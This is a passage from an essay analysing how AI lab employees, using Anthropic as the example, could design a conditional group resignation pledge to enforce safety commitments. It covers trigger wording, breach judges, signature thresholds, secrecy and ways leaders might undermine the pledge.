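Employees can speak more safely when colleagues might quit over their firing, even if the critics never threaten to leave themselves. Leaders have a reason to keep a critic if they expect ten more researchers to quit in response to the firing. If they expect everyone else to stay, they lose only one person's work and get some bad press.

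### A pledge to resign together

A conditional pledge is an attempt to organise that kind of support in advance. Each signer promises to resign after a certain breach, but only if enough others have promised the same. Staff at Anthropic might sign something like this:

> I will give notice within 30 days if Anthropic goes more than six months without publishing a Risk Report, or releases a frontier model with weaker protection against chemical and biological misuse than version 3.4 of its policy requires. This binds me only if at least N people on the agreed list have signed.

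The pledge's trigger should name version 3.4, because Anthropic could otherwise weaken the rule and then obey the weaker one. It should also cover a formal amendment that removes the protection, or leaders could argue that they had broken nothing. Both conditions concern firm commitments, so the signers are less likely to disagree about when to act.

The signers of a pledge would have to agree on who decides whether Anthropic has broken a commitment. Anyone can see whether a Risk Report is late, but it is much harder to tell whether a safeguard has become weaker. The signers could appoint three of the 200 or more employees who read the unredacted reports, and act if two of the three found a breach, but those three would be judging their own managers. An outside judge would be more independent, but would see only what Anthropic chose to show, and staff who supplied the rest could face the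 same accusation as OpenAI's researchers. The pledge could count Anthropic's refusal to show the judge the evidence as a breach, though some people would not sign on those terms.

In the worked example, losing forty researchers would cost Anthropic $3 billion, or $75 million each, and keeping the promise would cost $1 billion. If the damage rises in proportion to the number who leave, at least 14 must leave for the loss to exceed the cost of keeping the promise. Some signers will change their minds, so the pledge's minimum number of signers has to be higher. But a very high minimum may never be reached. If 60 senior researchers each had an independent 50% chance of signing, a minimum well above 30 would probably not be met.

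| Share of signers who really leave | Signatures needed | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| All | 14 | Almost certain |
| Half | 28 | About 74% |
| One third | 42 | About 0.1% |

The researchers' choices would not be independent, since friends and teammates influence each other. The calculation still shows how much depends on whether people keep their word.

The Free State Project offers some evidence on whether people keep such pledges. Its members promised to move to New Hampshire, to make the state more libertarian, once 20,000 people had signed. They reached that number in 2016 and were supposed to move within five years, but by the project's own count only about 6,000, less than a third, had done so by 2022. A researcher with other job offers might find it easier to resign than the signers found it to move.

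The names could stay secret until enough people have signed. A trusted outsider, such as a lawyer, could hold them and destroy them if the minimum was not reached by a certain date, so nobody would be left on a short public list. Staff would lose the encouragement of watching the total rise, which OpenAI's staff had in 2023. The minimum partly makes up for this, because each person can sign before knowing who else will.

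In the version of Granovetter's crowd where a second person with a threshold of 2 replaces the one with a threshold of 1, only the person with a threshold of 0 acts. If all 100 could sign a pledge that takes effect at 50 signatures, everyone with a threshold of 49 or less could sign safely, because at least 49 others would act with them. There are exactly 50 such people, so they would act together, and the rest would then join one by one.

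A completely secret pledge wouldn't work, because leaders can't respond to a threat they haven't heard of. Once enough people had signed, the lawyer could tell the board how many there were, which teams they came from and what would make them leave. The signers could keep their names private until a breach. But the pledge should eventually make the names public, because signers who are never named can quietly break their word.

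Leaders could weaken the pledge in several ways. They could offer large new grants of shares to everyone likely to have signed. They could find the organisers and move them to other projects, or dismiss them if they had broken a rule. If the pledge had only just reached its minimum number of signers and signers could withdraw, persuading one to do so would release all the others. The pledge should therefore stay binding once it has taken effect, even if some signers later drop out.

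A court is unlikely to force signers to keep a pledge to resign. Signers could each set aside money that would go to charity if they stayed after a breach, but a penalty large enough to worry someone with $100 million would deter most of their colleagues from signing. They would also need legal advice about insider trading. Investors would want to know if forty senior researchers were about to leave, so signers who sold shares before the news came out might be trading on inside information.

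The strongest argument for breaking the pledge is that a company needs its careful people more than ever once it has broken its safety commitments, and the pledge can't remove that argument. Colleagues could discuss it before they sign, and leave out anyone who thinks they would stay.

Even a well-drafted pledge would do little to bring back the promise to pause. The year-long pause in the worked example cost $20 billion. At $75 million per departure, 267 researchers would have to leave to outweigh that cost. If only a third of signers kept their word, 801 would have to sign.
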